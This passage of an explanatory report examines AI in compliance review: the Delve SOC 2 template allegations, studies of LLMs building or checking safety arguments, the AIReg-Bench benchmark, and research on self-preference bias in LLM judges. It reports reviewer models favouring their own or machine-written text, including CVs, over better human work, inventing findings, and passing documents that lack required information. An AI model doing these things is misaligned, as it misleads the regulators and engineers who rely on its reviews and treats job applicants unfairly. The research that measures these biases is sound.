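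The MHRA has not banned AI and accepts that it can help companies explain technical problems and improve consistency. However a company drafts its reply, the agency wants experienced people to review it, someone with authority to sign it, and evidence for its factual claims. Companies may choose to disclose their use of AI, and inspectors will view this favourably. If a reply is inaccurate, incomplete or far too long, the MHRA may reject it, inspect the company sooner or refer the company to its Inspection Action Group, which considers regulatory action.

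### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies get through SOC 2 audits and similar checks. In March 2026, the Substack post *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. The anonymous writer claims to work for one of those customers.

The allegations rest largely on a spreadsheet that leaked in December 2025, with links to customers' draft audit reports. The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports, and deepdelver found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of them. Of the 494, 259 were Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months. All 259 stated that the accountant could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. They all also recorded that no customer had left and no key person had changed role.

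According to deepdelver, some drafts contained the tests, their results and the auditor's overall conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its business. If an auditor signed one of these drafts without doing any more work, the conclusion would have come before the evidence.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March, the company says that it provides draft audit reports, and that independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. It argues that reports resemble each other because companies adopt similar controls from the same standards. It also says the policies and board minutes it gives customers are templates for them to edit, not fake evidence.

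The argument about standards is reasonable for the descriptions of controls, since two companies that both require strong passwords will describe the rule in much the same way. It is much less convincing for the results. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be only about 7%, assuming the companies were independent. At 95% each, it would be about two in a million. Some of the 259 files may have been tests by Delve's staff, since the spreadsheet included entries filled with random letters, but a somewhat lower count wouldn't change the conclusion much.

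Delve's better defence is that these were drafts. A sloppy draft does no harm if an auditor then tests the controls and rewrites the results. deepdelver claims to have compared drafts with final reports and found that the only addition was a digital signature, and shows a couple of examples. Identical wording makes it hard to believe auditors wrote up separate tests, but only their working papers could show what they did.

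According to the post, the writer's own company also adopted Delve's ready-made policies, even though staff knew they were inaccurate. Its public security page listed data recovery exercises that the company had never done. Delve's AI used the policies to answer about 70% of the questions in customers' security questionnaires, and its answers included the claim that the company regularly tested restoring its backups. Some customers never looked at the audit report, and others asked for the latest risk assessment or the report of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company had no penetration test report, and it lost deals while customers' security reviews dragged on. This is one anonymous person's account, but it matches the payroll company's problem almost exactly, including the backups.

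deepdelver describes the product as "practically devoid of any real AI" apart from the questionnaire tool. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik disputes this, citing the questionnaire tool and more than 600 automated tests. If the accusation is right, the reports came from a template with the customer's name filled in, so the case is evidence about boilerplate and missing independent review, but little evidence about documents that models write. A simple text search exposed the repeated sentences. A model would probably have made the problem harder to find, because it could easily have worded them differently for each customer.

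Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, also apologised in that statement, admitting that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free re-audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacts with audits. But he blamed the affair on an attacker who he said had bought the product under false pretences to steal data, and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with facts taken out of context. Delve has since parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to a cofounder quoted in an Economic Times report that Infinity Compliance reposted.

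The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC audits, says in a notice on its ethics page that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, and promises to act against any members who broke professional standards. The notice does not name Delve or report any findings.

The institute has also changed how accounting firms check one another's work. In guidance from May 2026, it warns that reading one audit file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If there are signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, the reviewer may select about five audits by different partners and compare them. The audits do not meet professional standards if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody designed them for the client.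 Comparing audits seems sensible, because any one of the 259 reports, read alone, could have come from a company with a quiet few months.

### Can a model do the thinking?

In the cases so far, people skipped work that a document was meant to record. Some researchers hope that models can do part of that work, such as building a safety argument or looking for its weak points. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025), who both work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, looked for evidence that models can do this.

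A literature search found 14 works on using language models with assurance arguments. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal notation. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight reported testing how well the idea worked.

Four works tested the models' knowledge with quizzes. One group asked 13 questions and set 6 small writing tasks, such as producing a goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman were unimpressed because the answers are in manuals anyone can find online. Knowing how to draw a safety argument is also very different from knowing whether an aircraft is safe.

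Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something that people had written. One group took 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the same system that CoDefeater used, and asked a model for defeaters. Human assessors then judged whether the model's answers matched each human-written defeater completely, partially or not at all, and found complete matches for more than half.

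Graydon and Lehman see two problems with this. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have memorized them. The examples were also small. Real aircraft have to satisfy several long standards for development and safety assessment, and academic examples leave most of that out. They conclude that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to a full safety argument in any field.

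When a test uses human answers as the key, a model also gets no credit for identifying a real danger that the human authors overlooked. Some studies found that a model produced the wrong number of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number would be.

Other tests compared several models or prompts with each other, which can show which one is best but not whether it is good enough. Overall, Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown that the idea works and that the tools remain "experimental". They also conclude that the idea might make systems less safe or fail to save money.

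They worry mainly about the people using the tools. Twelve of the 14 works aimed to make assurance more effective, and six aimed to make it cheaper. But most of the cost of a safety argument comes from gathering data and thinking, and a tool that saves typing doesn't reduce that cost. Engineers who use one may even think less. Checking a model's argument is a different job from building one, and nobody knew how well people do it. The slides include a small example of what a checker would face. Someone had searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The AI summary gave orderly advice on writing a safety case, but it treated "PES" as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves.

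Models have improved a lot since these studies, so a May 2025 finding of "no evidence" doesn't mean current models can't do the work. Graydon and Lehman's description of models as repeating patterns without regard for truth now looks too sweeping. The Idaho team's newer models gave the correct leakage limit, whereas GPT-4o invented one. But the problem with reproducing published examples remains and may be worse, because newer models may have trained on more of them.

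People who favour the tools reply that doing the work by hand goes badly too. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review for assurance cases, notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Writing and maintaining such a case can take months, and people make mistakes. The study even cites Graydon and Lehman in support of this. It assumes, but does not show, that partly automated methods should speed up the work, though the assumption is plausible. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of manual work going badly, since experienced people spent four years on a document that missed the main dangers.

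Parasoft, a company that sells testing tools for safety-critical software, has replied to the NASA review. It describes teams exporting test logs, labelling by hand the tables that link requirements to tests, and drafting GSN diagrams line by line. It argues that models can draft all of this "so long as we constrain them to verifiable sources". Parasoft has an obvious interest in the answer, but the condition is a good one. If a model fills in a table from a test log, an engineer can check each row against the log, and the model isn't left to make any judgement about safety. The condition protects much less when the model writes the argument, because the conclusion may not follow from the sources even if they are all genuine.

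Both sides want people to check the output, and both accept that models can save some clerical work. They disagree about how much of the job is clerical, and about whether engineers who start from a good draft will look as hard for what is missing. Graydon and Lehman want experiments on this, with a fair comparison. If a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of failure, a printed checklist of those patterns might help an engineer just as much, for far less money. None of the three kinds of study they reviewed tests whether it would.

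## How closely do reviewer models match expert judgement?

Researchers usually test a reviewer model by giving the same documents to the model and to human experts, then comparing their scores. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIReg-Bench* with documents that a language model had written. The documents imitate the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. Companies publish very little real documentation of this kind, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much.

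### How a model wrote the test

The author model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. First, it generated fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses: managing road traffic, supplying gas, assessing students, detecting cheating in exams, hiring, dismissing staff, scoring credit and dispatching emergency services. Next, it took one system and one article of the Act and proposed subtle ways for the system to breach that article. The test uses five articles, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote a piece of technical documentation that contained the breach without pointing it out. The prompt allowed it to make up realistic evidence and findings.

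This produced 120 excerpts, 15 for each use. Marino and colleagues steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

One excerpt describes the SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a fictional system that predicts hazards on city roads. It breaches Article 10, which requires representative training data, because the developer collected data mainly from wealthy central districts. As a result, the system underestimates danger in poorer areas and suburbs. The excerpt openly states that outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied under 12% of the incident reports, and that the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The developer tried to correct the problem but only partly succeeded.

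Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and one law student supplied the expert judgements. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The instructions allowed about 20 minutes per excerpt and banned language models. SafeRoute's scores were 2, 3 and 3.

The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one unusually strict and the other unusually generous, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. The team kept both annotators' scores because dropping people after seeing the results would have been hard to defend.

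Each excerpt's reference score is the median of its three expert scores. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the reference score is 5, and a model that gave a 1, as one expert did, would be off by four points.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose experts score five documents 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a model scores them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Each of the model's scores is one point too high.

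Signed bias, the average of the model's score minus the experts' score, is +1 here. A positive bias means the model is lenient, tending to score documents higher than the experts do. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model with zero bias may still be wrong about every document.

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the model ranks the documents in the same order as the experts do. In this example it is a perfect 1 because the order is identical.

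Weighted kappa measures whether the scores themselves agree, after allowing for chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the paired scores) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

Because the gaps are squared, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. In the example, the average squared gap is 1. Pairing expert and model scores at random would give an average of 3.08, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68. Kappa is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

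A company choosing which of its draft documents to fix first needs a model whose scores have a good rank correlation with the experts' scores. A regulator that passes every document scoring 4 or more also needs the model's bias to be near zero, because a lenient model will pass documents that the experts would have failed.

### What the models scored

Marino and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model the system description, the text of the article, the excerpt, and much the same instructions as the experts received.

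| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Signed bias | Scored above experts | Scored below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
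| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts. It gave exactly the reference score for 60% of the excerpts and was within one point on all but 7 of the 120. It gave SafeRoute a 3 and explained, much as the experts did, that the documentation identified the bias properly but the developer had not fixed it.

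Five of the ten models were lenient and five were strict. The most lenient was o3 mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored about 65 excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 lower. Scoring too high was its main fault, since it ranked the excerpts slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, which has a much higher kappa.

Marino and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing GPT-4o's instruction from "rigorous but fair" to "harsh but fair". The bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, as did the rank correlation, from 0.842 to 0.791. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not have changed their order, so GPT-4o must have marked down some of the wrong excerpts. Withholding the text of the law did more damage, lowering kappa to 0.654 and raising the bias to 0.583, perhaps because a reviewer who can't see the requirement has less to object to.

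Marino and colleagues tested whether a model could have replaced an expert on the panel. Using 60 excerpts, they left out one annotator at a time and checked whether the model or the omitted annotator agreed more closely with the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

This is better evidence than the comparison between Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651. Gemini's figure compares the model with a median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the experts' figure compares individuals with one another. Some models also agreed with each other more than with the experts. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92, partly because they were similarly lenient.

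### What the benchmark leaves out

The prompt used to generate the breaches barred gpt-4.1-mini from relying on lies or missing details, so any fault had to be in the system itself and described in the documentation. This suits a test of legal judgement, but it makes every excerpt unusually honest. A real developer with SafeRoute's problem might never have compared the suburbs with the centre, or might have left the comparison out of the documentation.

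The systems in this benchmark are also fictional, so no excerpt can misdescribe a real one. The benchmark therefore cannot include a case like the payroll company's August log entry, which records a backup test that nobody carried out, because there is no real server to check the entry against.

A language model wrote the benchmark's breaches, which were meant to be subtle. With shorter early prompts, gpt-4.1-mini wrote breaches that were "exceedingly obvious, superficial, and unrealistic". Longer prompts improved them, and the experts' median score for plausibility was 4 out of 5. Even so, a model may spot faults written by another model more easily than the ones real engineers make. And since the benchmark contains no human-written documents, it can't show whether reviewer models favour machine-written text.

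Each excerpt deals with a single article, which the reviewer is given. Someone reviewing a full technical file first has to find the relevant passages. Marino and colleagues' interviews with compliance professionals also suggest that real assessments involve long exchanges with technical staff.

Current models are much more capable than the ten in the table, so 0.863 is a poor guide to how well the best models can do now. But this test leaves limited room for improvement because the three people whose judgements it uses disagree so much. Beyond some point, a model could raise its kappa only by copying their quirks.

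### Scores that a constant answer can match

A high rate of agreement with experts can be nearly worthless as evidence of a model's judgement if most of the right answers are the same. If experts give the same answer in 95% of cases, a model that always gives that answer will agree with them 95% of the time. Two studies of compliance review have this problem.

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned the AI Act's documentation rules into 65 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are instructions for users. They used published IBM tutorials to draft documentation for two prototype systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs. The drafts lacked about half of the required information.

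Three tools then looked for the gaps. Two were 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) that read the documentation directly. The third, DoXpert, uses a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which GPT-4 answers only from the paragraphs closest to each question or replies that it cannot answer. DoXpert was right on 82% of the questions for the medical system and 83% for the credit system. GPT-4 was right on 69% and 71%, and GPT-3.5 on about half, because it found almost nothing missing.

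The team added text wherever DoXpert had found a gap and ran DoXpert again to confirm that the gap had closed. The credit documentation grew from 10 pages to 21. Three legal experts then answered the same 65 questions about the finished documents. The table shows how often each tool's answers matched those of the expert majority, and includes a line for a hypothetical tool that answers yes to every question.

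| | Credit approval | Medical costs |
|---|---|---|
| DoXpert | 63 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Always "yes" | 61 of 65 | 53 of 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59 of 65 | 54 of 65 |
| GPT-4 | 35 of 65 | 31 of 65 |

DoXpert scored 63 out of 65, only two more than a reviewer that always answered yes would have scored. GPT-3.5 was nearly useless on the drafts but also scored well here, because it tended to answer yes and that was usually correct for these documents. GPT-4 answered no far too often. For example, it wrongly reported that the credit file contained no EU declaration of conformity.

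Sovrano and colleagues include a baseline that always answers yes, and acknowledge that the imbalance between yes and no answers makes the results hard to interpret. The drafts were a fairer test of the tools because about half of the answers should have been no. However, the reference answers came from the research team, not from independent lawyers.

Pairs of experts gave the same answer to between 71% and 88% of the questions, but two people will often agree by chance when nearly every answer is yes. Researchers use kappa to correct for this, and the experts' kappas were between 0.15 and 0.46.

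The other lopsided test comes from financial auditing. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the accounting firm PwC Germany on reports that follow either international or German accounting rules. Existing software picked out the passages relevant to each requirement, and the model decided whether they complied. PwC's auditors had already labelled the answers. The models were three versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive.

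PwC cared most about catching passages that did not comply. The largest Llama 2 model did this best on the international reports. It caught 96% of the non-compliant passages, and 80% of its "no" answers were right, which gives an F1 score (a standard measure that combines the two figures) of 87.5%. But 82 of the 100 labels in that sample were "no", so answering "no" every time would have scored about 90%.

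The percentages correspond to Llama answering "no" 96 times in a sample of about 100, and 77 of those answers were correct. Llama said "no" so often that an auditor who used it would still have to look at nearly every passage.

In the German sample, "unclear" was a possible answer when the passages did not contain enough information to decide, and the auditors used it for 23 of the 120 items. Berger and colleagues report that no model picked up on this category, possibly because the models were too confident in yes and no. This may be the study's most worrying result for compliance review, since "unclear" is often the correct answer and leads an auditor to look for more evidence. Berger and colleagues concluded that they were not confident in using such models unmodified for this work.

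### Fifteen out of fifteen

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) has a different weakness: its test was too easy. The paper describes a tool that checks French texts against 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal documents. The tool uses gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released openly in 2025, to score each text from 0 to 1. Texts that score 0.80 or below fail.

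A language model wrote the 15 test texts, and the researchers labelled them. Five conformed to the law, five contained one violation and five contained several. The tool classified all 15 correctly. With so few texts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

The texts are short statements by invented governments. In one of the failing texts, a state bans all exports of medicine to "Vostaria", including essential medicines for civilians. In another, a government threatens cyberattacks unless its neighbour signs a trade agreement within 48 hours. A reader can find something wrong with these texts without consulting legal documents such as the Paris Agreement or Quebec's privacy law. The tool also made little use of the legal documents, because it gave the model the same short summary of them for every text.

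Every conforming text scored at least 0.90 and every other text scored 0.05 or less. No scores fell in between, so the study provides no information about partly compliant or ambiguous documents. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault explain this and warn against reading the result as a measure of accuracy in realistic conditions.

When a text fails, the same model can also rewrite it up to three times, using its own explanation of the failure. The study describes this step but includes no test of it. A rewritten statement about Vostaria could presumably pass while the ban on medicine stayed in force.

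### Generic and invented findings

A regulator or engineer needs a review to explain what is wrong as well as give a score. *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025) examined what models write when asked for that explanation. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed text versions of four assurance cases that people had drawn up as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The cases covered a lane management system in cars, a component of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that delivers painkillers and a messaging server.

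The models applied four criteria from the notation's published standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is expressed fully and clearly, and whether it survives criticism. Using three kinds of prompt and repeating each review five times, they produced 960 reviews in total. Each review scored the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

The models' average scores were all fairly close to 3, but their scores for individual cases barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This probably exaggerates the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 2 against a 3 the same as a 1 against a 5, and it tends to be low when most scores are bunched together. Even so, these scores would be little use for deciding which of two safety cases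 is better.

The study had no expert review to compare the models with, so it can't show how many real faults they found. Instead, one of the researchers rated all 960 reviews, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When DeepSeek-R1 was given a worked example and step-by-step instructions, its criticisms of the arguments scored 1.1 for being informative but 3.0 for being useful to the engineer.

Generic findings were most common with the simplest prompts, but the fullest prompt produced them too. Given that prompt, DeepSeek-R1 objected that the Baidu case's operational testing logs might not support the claims resting on them if the logs did not cover both design and operation. The study presents this as a success, but the same objection applies to any test log in any safety case. DeepSeek-R1 had not seen the logs, and its objection, like empty assurance text, would read the same whether they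 were excellent or worthless.

One clear example of an invented finding comes from a review of the painkiller pump's safety case, which labels two different goals G3. The first, that the design prevents the pump from delivering too much, has no support. The second, that the design prevents it from delivering too little, has evidence below it. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence, apparently because they shared a label. An engineer who trusted that review would waste time looking for evidence already in the document.

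The notation's rules forbid duplicate labels. The models generally caught at least half of the duplicates but not all, though GPT-4.1 once listed all five in the pump's case. The models also missed some unsupported claims. Ordinary software could find every duplicate label instantly, so it would make little sense to rely on a language model for this.

The study also counts it as a mistake when the models flagged the absence of supporting documents that they had not been given. Such a comment is a nuisance to an engineer who has those documents, but it may be sensible if the reader is a regulator who has only the diagram.

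Older models could also justify a pass when the required information was missing. In the study of AI Act documentation, GPT-3.5 judged that a draft answered the question about installation instructions well, while noting that the instructions were "not explicitly mentioned". When asked for evidence of a risk management system, it cited the methods that the software used to explain its decisions.

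*Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives a model passages from both a company's documents and the safety standard. In earlier work, the model sometimes mistook the standard for the company's documentation, so it could treat a rule that developers must test their software as evidence that the company's developers had done so. Training GPT-4o-mini on examples from real safety-critical software projects improved the correctness of its answers by 7%.

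### Right about the text, wrong about the system

All of these tests that have a reference compare a model with people who read the same text, so agreement does not show that the text is true. In a hypothetical set of files from 100 companies, experts pass 60, but 12 of those 60 describe tests and safeguards that do not exist. The other 88 files are accurate. A reviewer model that agrees with the experts on every file has a kappa of 1, but it wrongly passes the same 12 companies.

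Scoring a reviewer model by its agreement with experts can penalise it for being right. If the model flags a suspiciously tidy test log that the experts accept, its score drops even if nobody ran the test.

Experts can use evidence from outside the text. Bolton and colleagues explain that an independent assessor of railway software may carry out audits and inspections and watch tests during development. The assessor's final judgement rests partly on those visits.

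SafeRoute's marks depended on what its developer admitted. If the system were real, the developer could probably have raised its marks by deleting the paragraphs about the suburbs. The experts and Gemini might then have agreed on a 5, even though the system would still underestimate the danger on suburban roads.

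## Do reviewer models favour machine-written text and miss the same faults?

AIReg-Bench could not show whether reviewer models favour machine-written text, because a language model wrote all 120 of its excerpts. The best evidence comes from tests outside compliance, which used news summaries, product listings, CVs and exam questions.

A generous score and a missed fault are separate problems. Suppose an engineer at the payroll company and an author model write equally good accounts of the same four restores, and the reviewer model gives the engineer a 3 and the author model a 4. The 4 is too generous, but the reviewer may still have found every fault in the account. Now suppose a change of backup software in June has made the May restore irrelevant. An author model that misses this will write that all four restores support the claim. A reviewer model with similar training may miss it too,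 even if it scores strictly. Someone who knew how generous the reviewer was could lower its scores to compensate, but that would not reveal the change of software.

### Do models favour their own writing?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text like its own, above equally good text by others. The hard part of testing for it is establishing that the texts are equally good.

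In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles, then chose between one of their own summaries and one by another model or a person, with no indication of who had written which. All three preferred their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

Nobody rated the quality of the summaries, but comparing the models' choices partly tests whether quality explains their preferences. If, for example, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each chose their own summaries over the other's 60% of the time, at least one would have to be responding to something other than quality. The actual percentages did add up to more than 100% for each pair of models. This test doesn't work for the human summaries, because no people were choosing between summaries.

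Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it favoured them. When the team swapped the author labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summaries wrongly labelled as theirs, but only in one of the two collections of articles. This shows that a label can change a model's choice, but it doesn't prove that models favour their own unlabelled text because they recognise it.

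Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

### Does familiar text score higher?

Another explanation is that models favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. For a text of N words, perplexity is

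exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(word | the words before it)).

If the model assigned every word in the text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely words. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model because it consists of words to which the model assigned high probabilities.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured quality by people's votes in 33,000 conversations, each comparing two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, and three of the others were slightly biased against their own answers.

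The team then compared the judges' choices with the perplexity of the answers. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and at a given perplexity it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. The team couldn't test GPT-4 this way because they had no access to its perplexity values, so the evidence for this explanation comes from weaker models.

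This explanation is worrying for compliance review. "Completed restoration testing in line with the backup policy" is much more predictable than "39 matched, 1 failed (missing index), ticket 3371", because no model could predict the ticket number. A reviewer that rewards familiarity might therefore favour empty assurance text over a real test record. This is an inference from chatbot answers, and a prompt that asks for dates and row counts would push the reviewer the other way.

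Later work suggests that familiarity explains only part of the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences and differences in perplexity, which would account for at most about 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the texts that were most predictable to each judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.03 on medical questions but 1.48 on programming tasks. It rose to 1.88 for programs that the judge recognised as its own, so recognition may matter after all.

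### Product listings

A regulator's reviewer model will often read text written by another model or a person. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour machine-written text in general. Five models chose products, academic papers and films, each time comparing a description written by a person with one written by a model.

GPT-4 reduced each human-written product description to a list of facts, and the models wrote from that list so that the content would stay similar. Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose between the descriptions without knowing who wrote them. If people liked the machine-written descriptions as much as the models did, better writing could explain the models' preference.

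| Description by | Subject | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The difference for products is too large to explain easily by quality as people judge it. The other differences are smaller, and the human figures come from just 13 research assistants, six for each subject. The assistants may also have wanted something different from a product listing than an ordinary buyer would.

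The same five models did the writing and the choosing, so the results can also show whether each model preferred its own text to other models' text. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found almost no sign of such a preference. Models chose a product description over the human one 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves, and 77.5% of the time when another model had. Across all three subjects, the estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business, but the calculation uses public data that anyone can check.

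All five models date from 2024 or earlier. If current reviewer models have the same bias, a regulator that switched to another developer's model would still have a reviewer that favours machine-written prose.

### CVs

Hiring resembles compliance review more closely, because applicants use models to write documents that employers use models to read. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 real CVs written before language models were in wide use. Each model read a CV with the opening summary removed and wrote a new summary. The same model then saw only the applicant's summary and its own, and chose the stronger one.

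Both summaries in each pair therefore described the same candidate, but one might have been better written. Xu and colleagues limited the length of the new summaries and adjusted the results statistically for features such as word count, tone and pronoun use. After the adjustment, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is the difference between the chances of choosing each summary, so 82% means that GPT-4o would choose its own about 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%.

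These features can't fully measure a summary's quality, and some of the applicants' summaries were only a few words long. Human annotators provided stronger evidence by comparing a smaller set of pairs without knowing the source of each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators thought the applicant's was better.

In comparisons between models, the pattern mostly disappeared. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. None of the biases was statistically significant when the annotators' choices were used to measure quality. Much of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference may be the general preference for machine-written text that Żatuchin found.

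In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, each model shortlisted four of ten CVs, two versions from each of five candidates. The versions with the model's own summary were still 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the CV lowered its bias from 82% to 61%. Letting two very small models vote alongside it lowered the bias to 30%, but two voters flipping coins would have lowered it to 41%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adding noise to the decision, which would also weaken GPT-4o's good judgements.

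### Is the machine-written text simply better?

A judge model that prefers its own answer may be right, since strong models often write the best answer. Researchers can test this with questions that have verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, and that much of this preference was justified because their answers were more often correct. But when a judge had answered a question wrongly, it still tended to favour its own answer. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this tendency.

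Even that may exaggerate the bias. A judge that couldn't solve a problem will probably also struggle to mark other attempts at it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for an equally wrong answer by a model of similar ability. According to Żatuchin's summary, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained after this comparison.

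Judges also differ in whether they favour their own work or other models' work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent models. GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Żatuchin reports that the preference vanished on three of the four marking criteria once the scores were adjusted for the quality of the work and the severity of the judge. Żatuchin also reports that in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which used pairs of equal quality, eight of the 20 judges favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

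*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, controls for quality by comparing the rank a medical answer gets from its author with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the authors' names did not remove the bias, which was about 8% lower when the names were revealed.

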